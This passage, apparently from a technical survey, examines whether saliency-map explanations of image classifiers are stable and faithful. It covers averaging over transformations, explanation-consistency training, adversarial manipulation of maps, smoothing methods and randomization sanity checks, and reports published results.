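| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 0.434 | 0.449 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.819 | 0.875 |
| LRP, a variant with high stability | 0.923 | 0.796 | 0.792 |

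Saliency maps were mostly less stable than predictions, especially under rotation, scaling and translation. Training on altered images seemed to make little difference for brightness changes, since the maps of a network trained with limited augmentation were about as stable as those in the table.

The low scores are hard to interpret because they could reflect a real change in what the networks rely on, the resampling of pixels, or a fault in the method. The networks aren't invariant to these image changes, since the ranges were chosen to worsen their predictions. Rotation also blends pixels, which can lower the correlation between two finely detailed maps even if both highlight the same object. Brightening a photograph differs from re-encoding it, because nobody adjusts the model to match.

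The high scores also need caution. Guided Backpropagation had the best score in all three columns. But when Tětková and Hansen blackened the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution did worse than the other methods. They cite Nie and colleagues, who showed that both methods largely reconstruct the image and depend little on the model, which makes them similar to the edge detector. The LRP variants did well on both tests, which is better evidence that they track causally relevant features than stability alone.

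### Averaging maps over transformations

If a map doesn't move properly with the image, we can force it to. We transform the image in every way that the group allows, compute a map each time, move each map back to the original position, and take the average:

ē(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ e(gx).

To see that this is always equivariant, replace x with a transformed image hx:

ē(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ e(ghx) = (1/|G|) Σ_k h k⁻¹ e(kx) = h ē(x).

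The middle step substitutes k = gh, so g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹. As g runs through the whole group, k does too, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. The proof assumes nothing about the model, and assumes only that the method always gives the same map for the same image. Every such method passes the equivariance test after averaging, so passing is no longer evidence that the method is faithful.

Averaging can turn a correct explanation into a wrong one. Suppose a model outputs only the first pixel of the strip. Its gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) at every input, which correctly identifies that pixel. If we compute the gradient for all four shifts, move the maps back and average them, we get (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the uniform gray square. This map has a perfect equivariance score, but it doesn't show which pixel the model uses, since a model that outputs only the third pixel gets the same map.

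Averaging does less harm when the model is exactly invariant. A faithful map already satisfies g⁻¹e(gx) = e(x), so averaging does not change it. Averaging also helps by spreading out or cancelling errors tied to fixed positions in the frame, though it does not remove errors that move with the image, like those of the edge detector.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the corresponding result for example-based and concept-based explanations. Averaging these explanations over the transformed inputs makes them invariant, without having to transform each one back first. They recommend averaging only when the model itself is invariant, and they prefer methods that don't need it. They suggest reading the averaged explanation as an explanation of the whole set of equivalent inputs rather than of one input.

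A current method applies the idea to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. Their saliency maps often show a grid pattern that comes from the patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, remove it by averaging over 50 slightly transformed and noisy copies of the image, moving each result back. They limit rotations to 20 degrees either way, where predictions change little, so the result is only approximately equivariant. (Before averaging, DAVE also discards the part of the gradient that reflects how the network's attention weights would themselves change with the input.)

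The DAVE paper acknowledges that the suppressed patterns "contribute to the model's overall behavior", but argues that patterns that hardly vary between images don't help explain a particular prediction. Leaving them out is reasonable for finding out which part of a particular photograph mattered. But a DAVE map therefore doesn't fully account for what the model relies on, and it could hide a real dependence on where an object falls within the grid.

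DAVE's highest-scoring point fell on the labeled object 66% of the time for one transformer, against 54% for the best competing method. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can score well by landing on the object whether or not the model uses it. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that a fixed blob in the middle of the frame, drawn without looking at the image, gets almost the maximum score on a test of this kind when the objects are large and centered. Wróbel and colleagues also tested the model's response directly by removing pixels, starting with the lowest-ranked. The class probability fell less with DAVE's ranking than with the others they tried.

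### How many copies does an average need?

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study how quickly such averages settle down. Their analysis covers random changes of color and brightness, and added noise, where the maps don't have to be moved back. To keep the error in one pixel's average score below t, except with probability δ, it is enough to use

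m = (r² / 2t²) · ln(2/δ)

copies, where r is the width of the range in which the score can lie. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for gradients and LRP alike, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

The methods differ in r. For gradients, the bound on r grows with the size of the weights in every layer. For LRP-β, a version of LRP that multiplies positive contributions by 1 + β and negative ones by −β, the bound doesn't depend on the network's weights. It is 1 when β is 0, and otherwise 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ for a network with n layers.

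These guarantees are too loose to be of much practical use. With β = 1 and ten layers, r is 786,432. With β = 0, about 740 copies guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% probability. But the pixel scores add up to at most 1, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels the average score is at most about 0.00002, which is far smaller than an error of 0.05.

For 1,000 photographs and three networks, Binder and colleagues compared pairs of average maps, each made from a separate set of 25 to 100 copies of the photograph. The gap between the two averages was about 50 to 78,000 times larger for gradient-based maps than for LRP-β maps, but much of this reflects the different scales of the scores. After rescaling, the typical gap for gradients was still two to five times that for LRP-β with β = 0, while LRP-β with β = 1 had a smaller advantage and sometimes none. On a transformer, the gradient averages settled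 faster than those for another variant, LRP-γ. The researchers don't rank the methods by how fast their averages settle, and they would have little reason to, because a map that never changes settles after a single copy.

### Training a model to give consistent maps

Instead of repairing the map, a developer can retrain the model until its maps move correctly. The usual approach adds a penalty to the training loss:

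L = L_task + λ · D(A(tx), tA(x)).

Training can reward correct predictions and also penalize the model according to how much the saliency map of a flipped image differs from the flipped map of the original. The same penalty can be used for other transformations, and its strength is adjustable. Because training changes the model's weights, it might make the model rely on the same parts of both images, or it might only make the maps agree.

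Saliency maps can come to agree without any change in what the classifier relies on. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that adding the same function to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. If that function is the total brightness of the image minus the largest logit, the logit of the predicted class becomes the total brightness, and its gradient is a uniform map for every image. A penalty on differences between the maps for an image and its flipped copy would then be zero, however much the classifier's reliance changes when the image is flipped. Training may never find this solution, but the penalty does not rule it out.

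In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about Grad-CAM, which earlier methods of this kind used. If a map doesn't reliably show what drives a prediction, two maps can match even when the model used different evidence. They replace Grad-CAM with a search that tests the model's output directly.

The search, called LIMA, divides an image into 16 regions and starts from a black image. At each step it adds the region that most improves a score. The score is high when the visible regions support the predicted class, the model is confident, and the remaining regions alone don't support that class. The search stops when the support reaches 0.7. The researchers then transform the image and train the model so that, at each step, the matching region scores higher than the other candidates. A second term trains the model to reach a support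 of 0.7 from the matching regions alone. They apply this only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently and whose selected regions are compact.

They compared the result with two earlier methods, GC and CGC, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For these transformer models, GC and CGC used maps from a gradient-based method called Grad-ECLIP. Stability is the overlap between the selected regions before and after a flip, with a penalty for very large regions. Insertion and deletion measure how the prediction changes as the highest-ranked regions are added or removed. Better maps have higher insertion and lower deletion scores.

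| Model | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.4496 | 0.1363 |
| ViT-B/16 | GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.4269 | 0.1002 |
| ViT-B/16 | CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.4095 | 0.3127 |
| ViT-B/16 | Search-based | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.6840 | 0.0515 |
| ViT-L/16 | Baseline | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.4308 | 0.1396 |
| ViT-L/16 | Search-based | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.5494 | 0.0214 |

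Search-based training nearly doubled stability on the smaller model but lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, while GC and CGC left stability unchanged. This fits the argument that making gradient maps agree doesn't make the underlying evidence agree. However, the researchers computed stability, insertion and deletion with LIMA, the same search they used in training, so the LIMA-trained model's better scores are to be expected. When they used Grad-ECLIP to check whether maps fell on the labeled object, search-based training was slightly behind CGC on the larger model and led on one of two measures on the smaller one.

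The insertion scores show that the model itself has changed, because they come from its outputs. But the second training term directly rewards recognizing an object from a few regions on a black background. The model may have become better at classifying mostly black images without any change in which parts of a complete photograph it relies on.

Accuracy on transformed images is a fairer check because it doesn't depend on any explanation method. It rose by an average of 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network, across cropping, rotation, warping and scaling. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points respectively. The gains are small and uneven, with ConvNeXt-B getting slightly worse under cropping and rotation. There are no corresponding figures for GC or CGC.

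On images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, the error score was 38.75 after search-based training, 38.98 after CGC and 42.03 after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on gradient maps therefore seems to change a model's behavior too, and by nearly as much, even though the stability score did not show it. Including the ranking term in the search-based method raised accuracy on noisy images from 45.46% to 53.12%, so that term has an effect of its own.

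The figures need some caution. Jiao and colleagues give three different values for the share of the image that the selected regions cover (31%, 37% and 24%), though the other figures indicate that all three describe the same model. The manuscript also contains leftover drafting notes, including a reminder to check a metric's name.

So this kind of training probably changes the model and not just its maps, but it is less clear that the model now relies on the same parts of an image before and after a flip. A direct test would blank out matching regions in complete photographs and their flipped copies, and compare how much the output falls. It would have to use regions and replacement values that were not used in training.

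## Is an explanation wrong if a tiny input change alters it?

Flipping or brightening a photograph changes it visibly, but researchers have also found changes too small to see that substantially change the saliency map without changing the prediction. Whether the problem lies in the map or the model depends largely on how big a change to a feature we want the explanation to describe.

### Redrawing the map without changing the prediction

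Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the image network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and explained each prediction with maps of pixel scores from the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They then adjusted the pixels in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changed the map. No pixel's value could change by more than a fixed amount, and the predicted class had to stay the same. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's center of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

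Even when the researchers just moved every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whichever method they used. The general shape of the maps changed much less, so part of this was nearby pixels changing rank among themselves. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

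Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the whole map in advance. They looked for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

Here h is the explanation, t is the map they wanted, g is the network's output, and γ sets the penalty for changing that output. They ran the search on 100 ImageNet photographs for each explanation method, using the VGG-16 network. A photograph of a dog could end up with the explanation of a photograph of a cat. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

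The attack worked on the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution. PatternAttribution had been the only attribution method unaffected by the cat drawing in the constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, so a method that passes a test with one kind of change can still fail with another.

### Why the maps are so easy to change

The gradient is at right angles to the surface of inputs that share the same output. Moving along a flat part of that surface doesn't change the gradient's direction, but a short move along a sharply curved part can change it a lot, even though the output stays the same.

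The model that outputs the larger of two numbers is an extreme case. At (3.01, 3) its output is 3.01 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (3, 3.01) the output is still 3.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs with an output of 3.01 form two lines that meet at a corner, and one of these points is on each line. ReLU networks have a great many such corners.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned the idea into a bound. They replaced each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)), a rounded version whose bend gets sharper as β grows. If p and q are nearby inputs with the same output, and h is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

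‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighborhood, d is the distance measured along the surface, and C depends on the weights. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound stops limiting anything.

Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the Hessian H, the matrix of the output's second derivatives. A small input change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, which is zero for a linear model. They also showed why high-dimensional inputs such as images are vulnerable. In a model g(w·x), moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum can grow with the number of pixels, so the change can be large even when ε is small. In this one-layer model all the scores change by the same proportion, so changing the relative importance of the pixels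 requires at least a second layer.

### Measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over inputs x′ near x.

This is a local Lipschitz measure, after the mathematical term for a function whose rate of change has an upper limit. For the gradient of a ReLU network it can be infinite, because the gradient jumps at a corner however close together the two inputs are. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, avoided this by leaving out the denominator. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance r of the input:

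SENS(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Both measures assume that the model treats nearby inputs alike. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that a model can give two similar inputs the same label for different reasons. In a small network they trained, some points close to an input got the same label as it did, but their internal states looked like those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such cases, and propose three measures that all start from the relative change in the explanation, ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖.

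- Relative input stability divides this by the relative change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides it by the relative change in the model's internal state.
- Relative output stability divides it by the change in the logits, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where h now stands for the logits.

Each measure takes the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and a small constant prevents division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

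### An unstable gradient can be correct

The ripple from the four-pixel example can be studied on its own as f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = π/1000, or about 0.003. The output is only about 0.003 higher at the second point than at the first.

The gradient does badly on the measures above. The Lipschitz measure is at least 20/0.00314, or about 6,400, and the maximum sensitivity is 20 for any radius that includes both points. Relative output stability is also poor, at least 580, because it compares the model's outputs at the two inputs. Those outputs are nearly equal, even though the model responds in opposite ways to a small change in the input at each point.

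We can test whether the gradient is wrong by changing x and comparing the result with each explanation's prediction. The last column uses a slope of 1, the average slope over a neighborhood that covers several ripples.

| Increase in x | Starting point | Actual change in output | Gradient's prediction | Averaged slope's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | π/1000 | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | 0.0001 |
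| 0.1 | 0 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | π/1000 | 0.105 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The gradient and the averaged slope measure different things, since the gradient is accurate only for very small input changes and the averaged slope only for larger ones.

People who think instability accurately reflects the model can therefore cite cases like the first two rows. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results this way, writing that saliency "correctly captures the infinitesimal sensitivity at the two inputs" and attributing the difference between the maps to the network. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposing position, that instability is a defect of the explanation, and adopts as an axiom that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The practical case for this is strong, because a doctor who sees two indistinguishable scans with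 the same diagnosis but different regions highlighted can't tell where to take a biopsy.

Both positions seem partly right. A gradient can correctly describe how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in pixels, but the doctor wants to know about a region of tissue. The defense of the gradient also doesn't extend to every method. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so its scores are not slopes. When an attack turns its map of a dog into the map of a cat, the new map can't be defended as a correct set of slopes.

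Some questions have correct answers that must change abruptly as the input changes. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider people who want to know how to change their features to get a better decision. Suppose the model is x², and someone can move x by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 0.5. At x = −0.5 they can succeed only by moving left, and at x = 0.5 only by moving right. A score that points the right way must be negative at the first point and positive at the second, so if it changes continuously, it is zero somewhere in between. A person at that point can succeed by moving either way, but a score of zero doesn't give them a direction. SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

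Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both continuous and useful in this sense. One solution they suggest is to report every direction that works instead of just one. Their theorem concerns advice to people rather than what a model relies on, but it shows that we can't require every correct explanation to be continuous.

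### Which measurements tell the two apart?

Stability scores alone can't settle whether the method or the model is responsible, because they compare explanations with each other. We also need the effects of interventions at both inputs. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure provides a way to score these:

INFD = E[(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

I is a random change to the input, I · e(x) is the effect the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual effect. A lower score is better.

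Suppose two similar images have different maps. If the model relies on different pixels in the two images, each map should predict the effects of changes to its own image better than the other map does. If the same changes have the same effects on both images, the maps can't both be right about changes of that size. In the ripple example, the two gradients pass this test for increases of 0.0001 and fail it for increases of 0.1.

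Yeh and colleagues show that the choice of I determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. If I is a tiny change to one feature at a time, that explanation is the gradient. If I removes random sets of features with particular probabilities, the explanation, once multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value. So someone has to decide which changes matter before using infidelity to rank two methods.

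### Averaging over noise

If SmoothGrad averages the gradient over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, its value in the ripple example is

1 + 10 cos(1000x) · exp(−(1000σ)²/2).

With σ = 0.001, the two slopes of 11 and −9 become about 7.1 and −5.1. With σ = 0.003 they are 1.1 and 0.9, and with σ = 0.01 both are practically 1. The user's choice of σ sets how wide a neighborhood the explanation describes.

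Averaging the gradients also gives the same result as averaging the outputs and then taking the gradient, so SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* analyzes smoothing as the explanation of a surrogate model and calls the resulting distortion an "explanation gap". According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), the upper bound on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is proportional to the model's steepest gradient and inversely proportional to the noise level σ. More noise therefore guarantees more stability, regardless of how the model behaves at finer scales.

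Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network differently, by replacing its ReLU units with softplus units when they compute the explanation. This takes one pass through the network, where SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. With a β of around 1, the method largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images, which suggests that the manipulation had mostly altered slopes over very short distances. Both kinds of smoothing were also harder to attack, even when the attacker knew about them.

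Gan and colleagues replace the average with something close to a median, which a few extreme scores can't distort. Suppose a pixel's score is above 0.5 in nine of ten noisy copies. If its median score were 0.5 or less, each copy would have at most a 50% chance of exceeding 0.5, and the chance of nine or more doing so would be at most about 1%. The method can therefore identify the pixel as significantly important from a small sample. But a median can also miss a pixel that the model relies on. If a pixel has a slope of 10 at 40% of the nearby points and zero at the rest, its average slope is 4 but its median is 0.

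In Gan and colleagues' experiments, the adjusted maps were more stable than the originals and did about as well on ordinary faithfulness tests. They did much better on tests that the researchers designed to use noisy copies of the image, as we would expect of maps that describe those copies.

### Combining several methods

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) instead average the maps of different methods. For each prediction, they choose nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and minimize sensitivity, infidelity, or the sum of the two, measured on 50 random changes to the input. They prove that the combined map never scores worse on the chosen measure than the weighted average of the individual maps' scores, and that the improvement is larger when the maps differ more.

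These are some of their results for seven methods on 500 photographs, using the ResNet18 network. The last column gives the change in the network's confidence after removing the highest-ranked 10% of pixels. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Explanation | Relative input stability | Infidelity, pixels set to zero | Removing top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation alone | 3.61 | 3.21 | −3.09 |
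| Equal weights | 5.33 | 3.16 | −2.21 |
| Weights tuned for stability | 3.27 | 2.97 | −3.36 |
| Weights tuned for infidelity | 5.73 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
| Weights tuned for both | 3.62 | 2.83 | −3.30 |

Tuning for stability gave worse infidelity than tuning for infidelity, as expected, but it gave the best result when the researchers removed pixels. So how much faithfulness we lose by tuning for stability depends on how we measure faithfulness. Tuning for stability alone is still flawed, because if one of the seven methods always produced the uniform gray square, it would get all the weight.

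### Does stability cost faithfulness?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations without extra work. For other models, they prove that smoothing the model with a kernel (a rule for averaging over nearby inputs) makes explanations strictly more robust. But they also prove that SmoothGrad explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) likewise finds that stronger smoothing takes SmoothGrad further from the plain gradient.

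Yeh and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that modest smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity. The table gives some of their results, and lower numbers are better throughout. They measured infidelity by removing squares of pixels, and "square removal" is the explanation that minimizes infidelity measured this way.

| Method | Sensitivity, MNIST | Infidelity, MNIST | Sensitivity, ImageNet | Infidelity, ImageNet |
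|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 1.20 | – | – |
| Square removal | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

The ripple example shows how both findings can hold. Smoothing made the predictions worse for an increase of 0.0001 and better for an increase of 0.1. Removing a whole square of pixels is a large change, so an average over a neighborhood can predict its effect better than the slope at one point. If explanations are judged by how closely they match the plain gradient, smoothing can't improve them. A trade-off between stability and faithfulness therefore exists for small input changes when the model isn't smooth, but it may disappear or reverse for larger ones. For a linear model, smoothing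 doesn't change the gradient, so it doesn't reduce faithfulness.

On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity was also the least stable. It was designed to have low infidelity, but not to be unstable. Anyone choosing among these methods by stability would have rejected the one that best predicted the effect of removing squares.

### Making the model itself more robust

Developers can try to get robust explanations as a side effect of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Under random noise, the adversarially trained networks' saliency maps were more stable. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, a faithfulness score based on removing pixels also rose, from 0.20 to 0.23 for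 the gradient and from 0.42 to 0.49 for integrated gradients.

This lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The new maps also describe a different model, so they can't show what the original network relied on.

Relative output stability got worse on all three sets of images, for example from 2.33 to 2.55 for the gradient on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. The scores may also have risen because adversarial training makes the output less sensitive, and this measure divides by the change in the output. If training reduced the change in a map from 40% to 30% and the change in the logits from 0.2 to 0.1, the score would rise from 2 to 3 even though the map had become more stable. Reporting the two changes separately would help.

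The researchers then added a layer that blurs the network's internal activations. Relative output stability was better than with adversarial training alone, but usually still worse than for the ordinary network. In a study, 65 graduate students rated the resulting maps as more informative and slightly more trustworthy, though such ratings aren't evidence of faithfulness.

### Methods that remove features

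SHAP uses the model's outputs rather than its slopes, which limits how unstable it can be. Each exact Shapley value averages differences between two outputs. If the baseline stays the same and a small input change moves each of those outputs by at most η, no score can change by more than 2η.

For the model that outputs the larger of two numbers, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (3.01, 0) at the input (3.01, 3) and (0, 3.01) at (3, 3.01). With the same baseline, the Shapley values only change from (1.51, 1.50) to (1.50, 1.51), because either feature alone keeps the output at about 3 and Shapley values include each feature's effect when the other is absent. In Yeh and colleagues' results for MNIST, SHAP also had lower sensitivity and lower infidelity than integrated gradients without smoothing.

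SHAP can still be unstable if the model's outputs change sharply. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared it with LIME, which changes the input at random many times and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the outputs. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a two-layer neural network varied a lot within small neighborhoods. Exact Shapley values vary this much only if the network's output changes sharply, either near the input or when some of the input's features are set to baseline values. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that the more likely a model is to be smooth between nearby inputs, the stronger the guarantee that SHAP and two other methods will explain those inputs similarly.

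Sampling adds instability unrelated to the model. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design, because each run draws a new set of altered inputs, and notes that approximations of SHAP also vary with the sample. Gan and colleagues show two runs of LIME that gave different maps for the same photograph. Running the method repeatedly on an unchanged input is an easy way to measure this instability. Only variation beyond that level can be due to the change in the input.

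## Does the explanation change when the trained weights are replaced by random ones?

We can detect an explanation that never changes, such as the uniform gray square, only by changing the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed its saliency maps. A map that stays exactly the same can't depend on anything the network learned.

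### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

One of their randomization tests replaces the trained weights with random numbers. For example, if the weights of 2x₁ + x₂ become −0.5 and 1.2, the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (−0.5, 1.2), so the gradient passes the test. Networks with many layers can be tested in two ways. In the cascading version, the researchers randomized the layer nearest the output, recomputed the maps, then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see whether a method responds to each layer.

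In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network of the same design until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the explanation of a CT scan stayed the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have been about the relation between scans and diagnoses.

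For the weight tests, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. The label test covered only the smaller networks. They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways:

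- Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. They computed it for the signed scores and again for the absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average level, contrast and pattern, patch by patch.
- A histogram-of-gradients correlation compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps.

They used the last two measures only on ImageNet. When they compared saliency maps with random noise, all of these measures were close to zero.

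### Which methods passed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, and became more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

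Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass this test and that Guided Backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps pixel by pixel, also fails. They also applied Guided Backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with random weights.

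Integrated gradients is harder to classify. After the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, the outline of a photographed bird was still recognizable in the map, and the correlation of absolute values also indicated some similarity to the original map. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

Multiplication by the input explains both results. Suppose gradient times input is applied to a strip of four pixels, (3, 0, 2, 0), and the gradient is (1, 2, 1, −1) in the trained network and (−2, 1, −1, 3) in the random one. The maps are (3, 0, 2, 0) and (−6, 0, −2, 0). They rank the pixels identically by absolute value, but their signed rank correlation is −1. The black pixels, whose input is 0, score zero whatever the weights are, and they should, because replacing a black pixel with a black baseline changes nothing. The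 outline that survives in the map is therefore correct, but someone looking at the map can't tell whether the network has learned anything.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization was about half as high on an Inception network. They recommend looking at maps both with and without the multiplier.

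### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model and no training data.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains how a gradient map can show an image's edges even when the network's weights are random. It uses a very small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. Each pixel feeds into nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the ones that are switched on. Inside an evenly colored area, all nine are on or all nine are off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient is different and the edge appears in the map.

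The gradient describes this small network exactly, so a map can look like the output of an edge detector and still be correct. But edges also tend to outline the object the network predicts, and people easily take the outline of a bird as confirmation that the network recognized the bird.

### Why a test for sameness needs a test for change

Guided Backpropagation passed the constant-shift test, and its maps were the most stable when Tětková and Hansen brightened and rotated photographs. Those results are much less impressive given that its maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones. A method that mostly redraws the image will give the same map whenever the picture is the same. An edge detector also passes the constant-shift test if every pixel shifts equally, because the differences between neighboring pixels don't change.

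Requiring only that the explanation change would be no better than requiring only invariance. A program that returns fresh random noise every time would pass, because its map changes whenever the weights are randomized, but it also changes when the weights and input stay the same. A faithful method has to pass both kinds of test, provided that the change made in each test has its intended effect.

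### Does a random network rely on different features?

A test of sameness assumes that changing the input doesn't change the model's reliance on features, while a randomization test assumes that the random network relies on different features from the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this second assumption may be false. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. If the output of a random network also depends on the digit, a correct map may highlight the digit for both networks.

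They describe the choice of task as a confounder, something that influences both the trained model and the images used in the test. To allow for it, they define the effect of training on the map of an image x as

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x).

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original experiments covered only standard tasks. The difference may be close to zero for one task and large for another.

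Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks where they knew what a good map should highlight. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from intact ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In the third, they combined pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes.

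Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. In the espresso example, its map of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map of a random network covered both pictures. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

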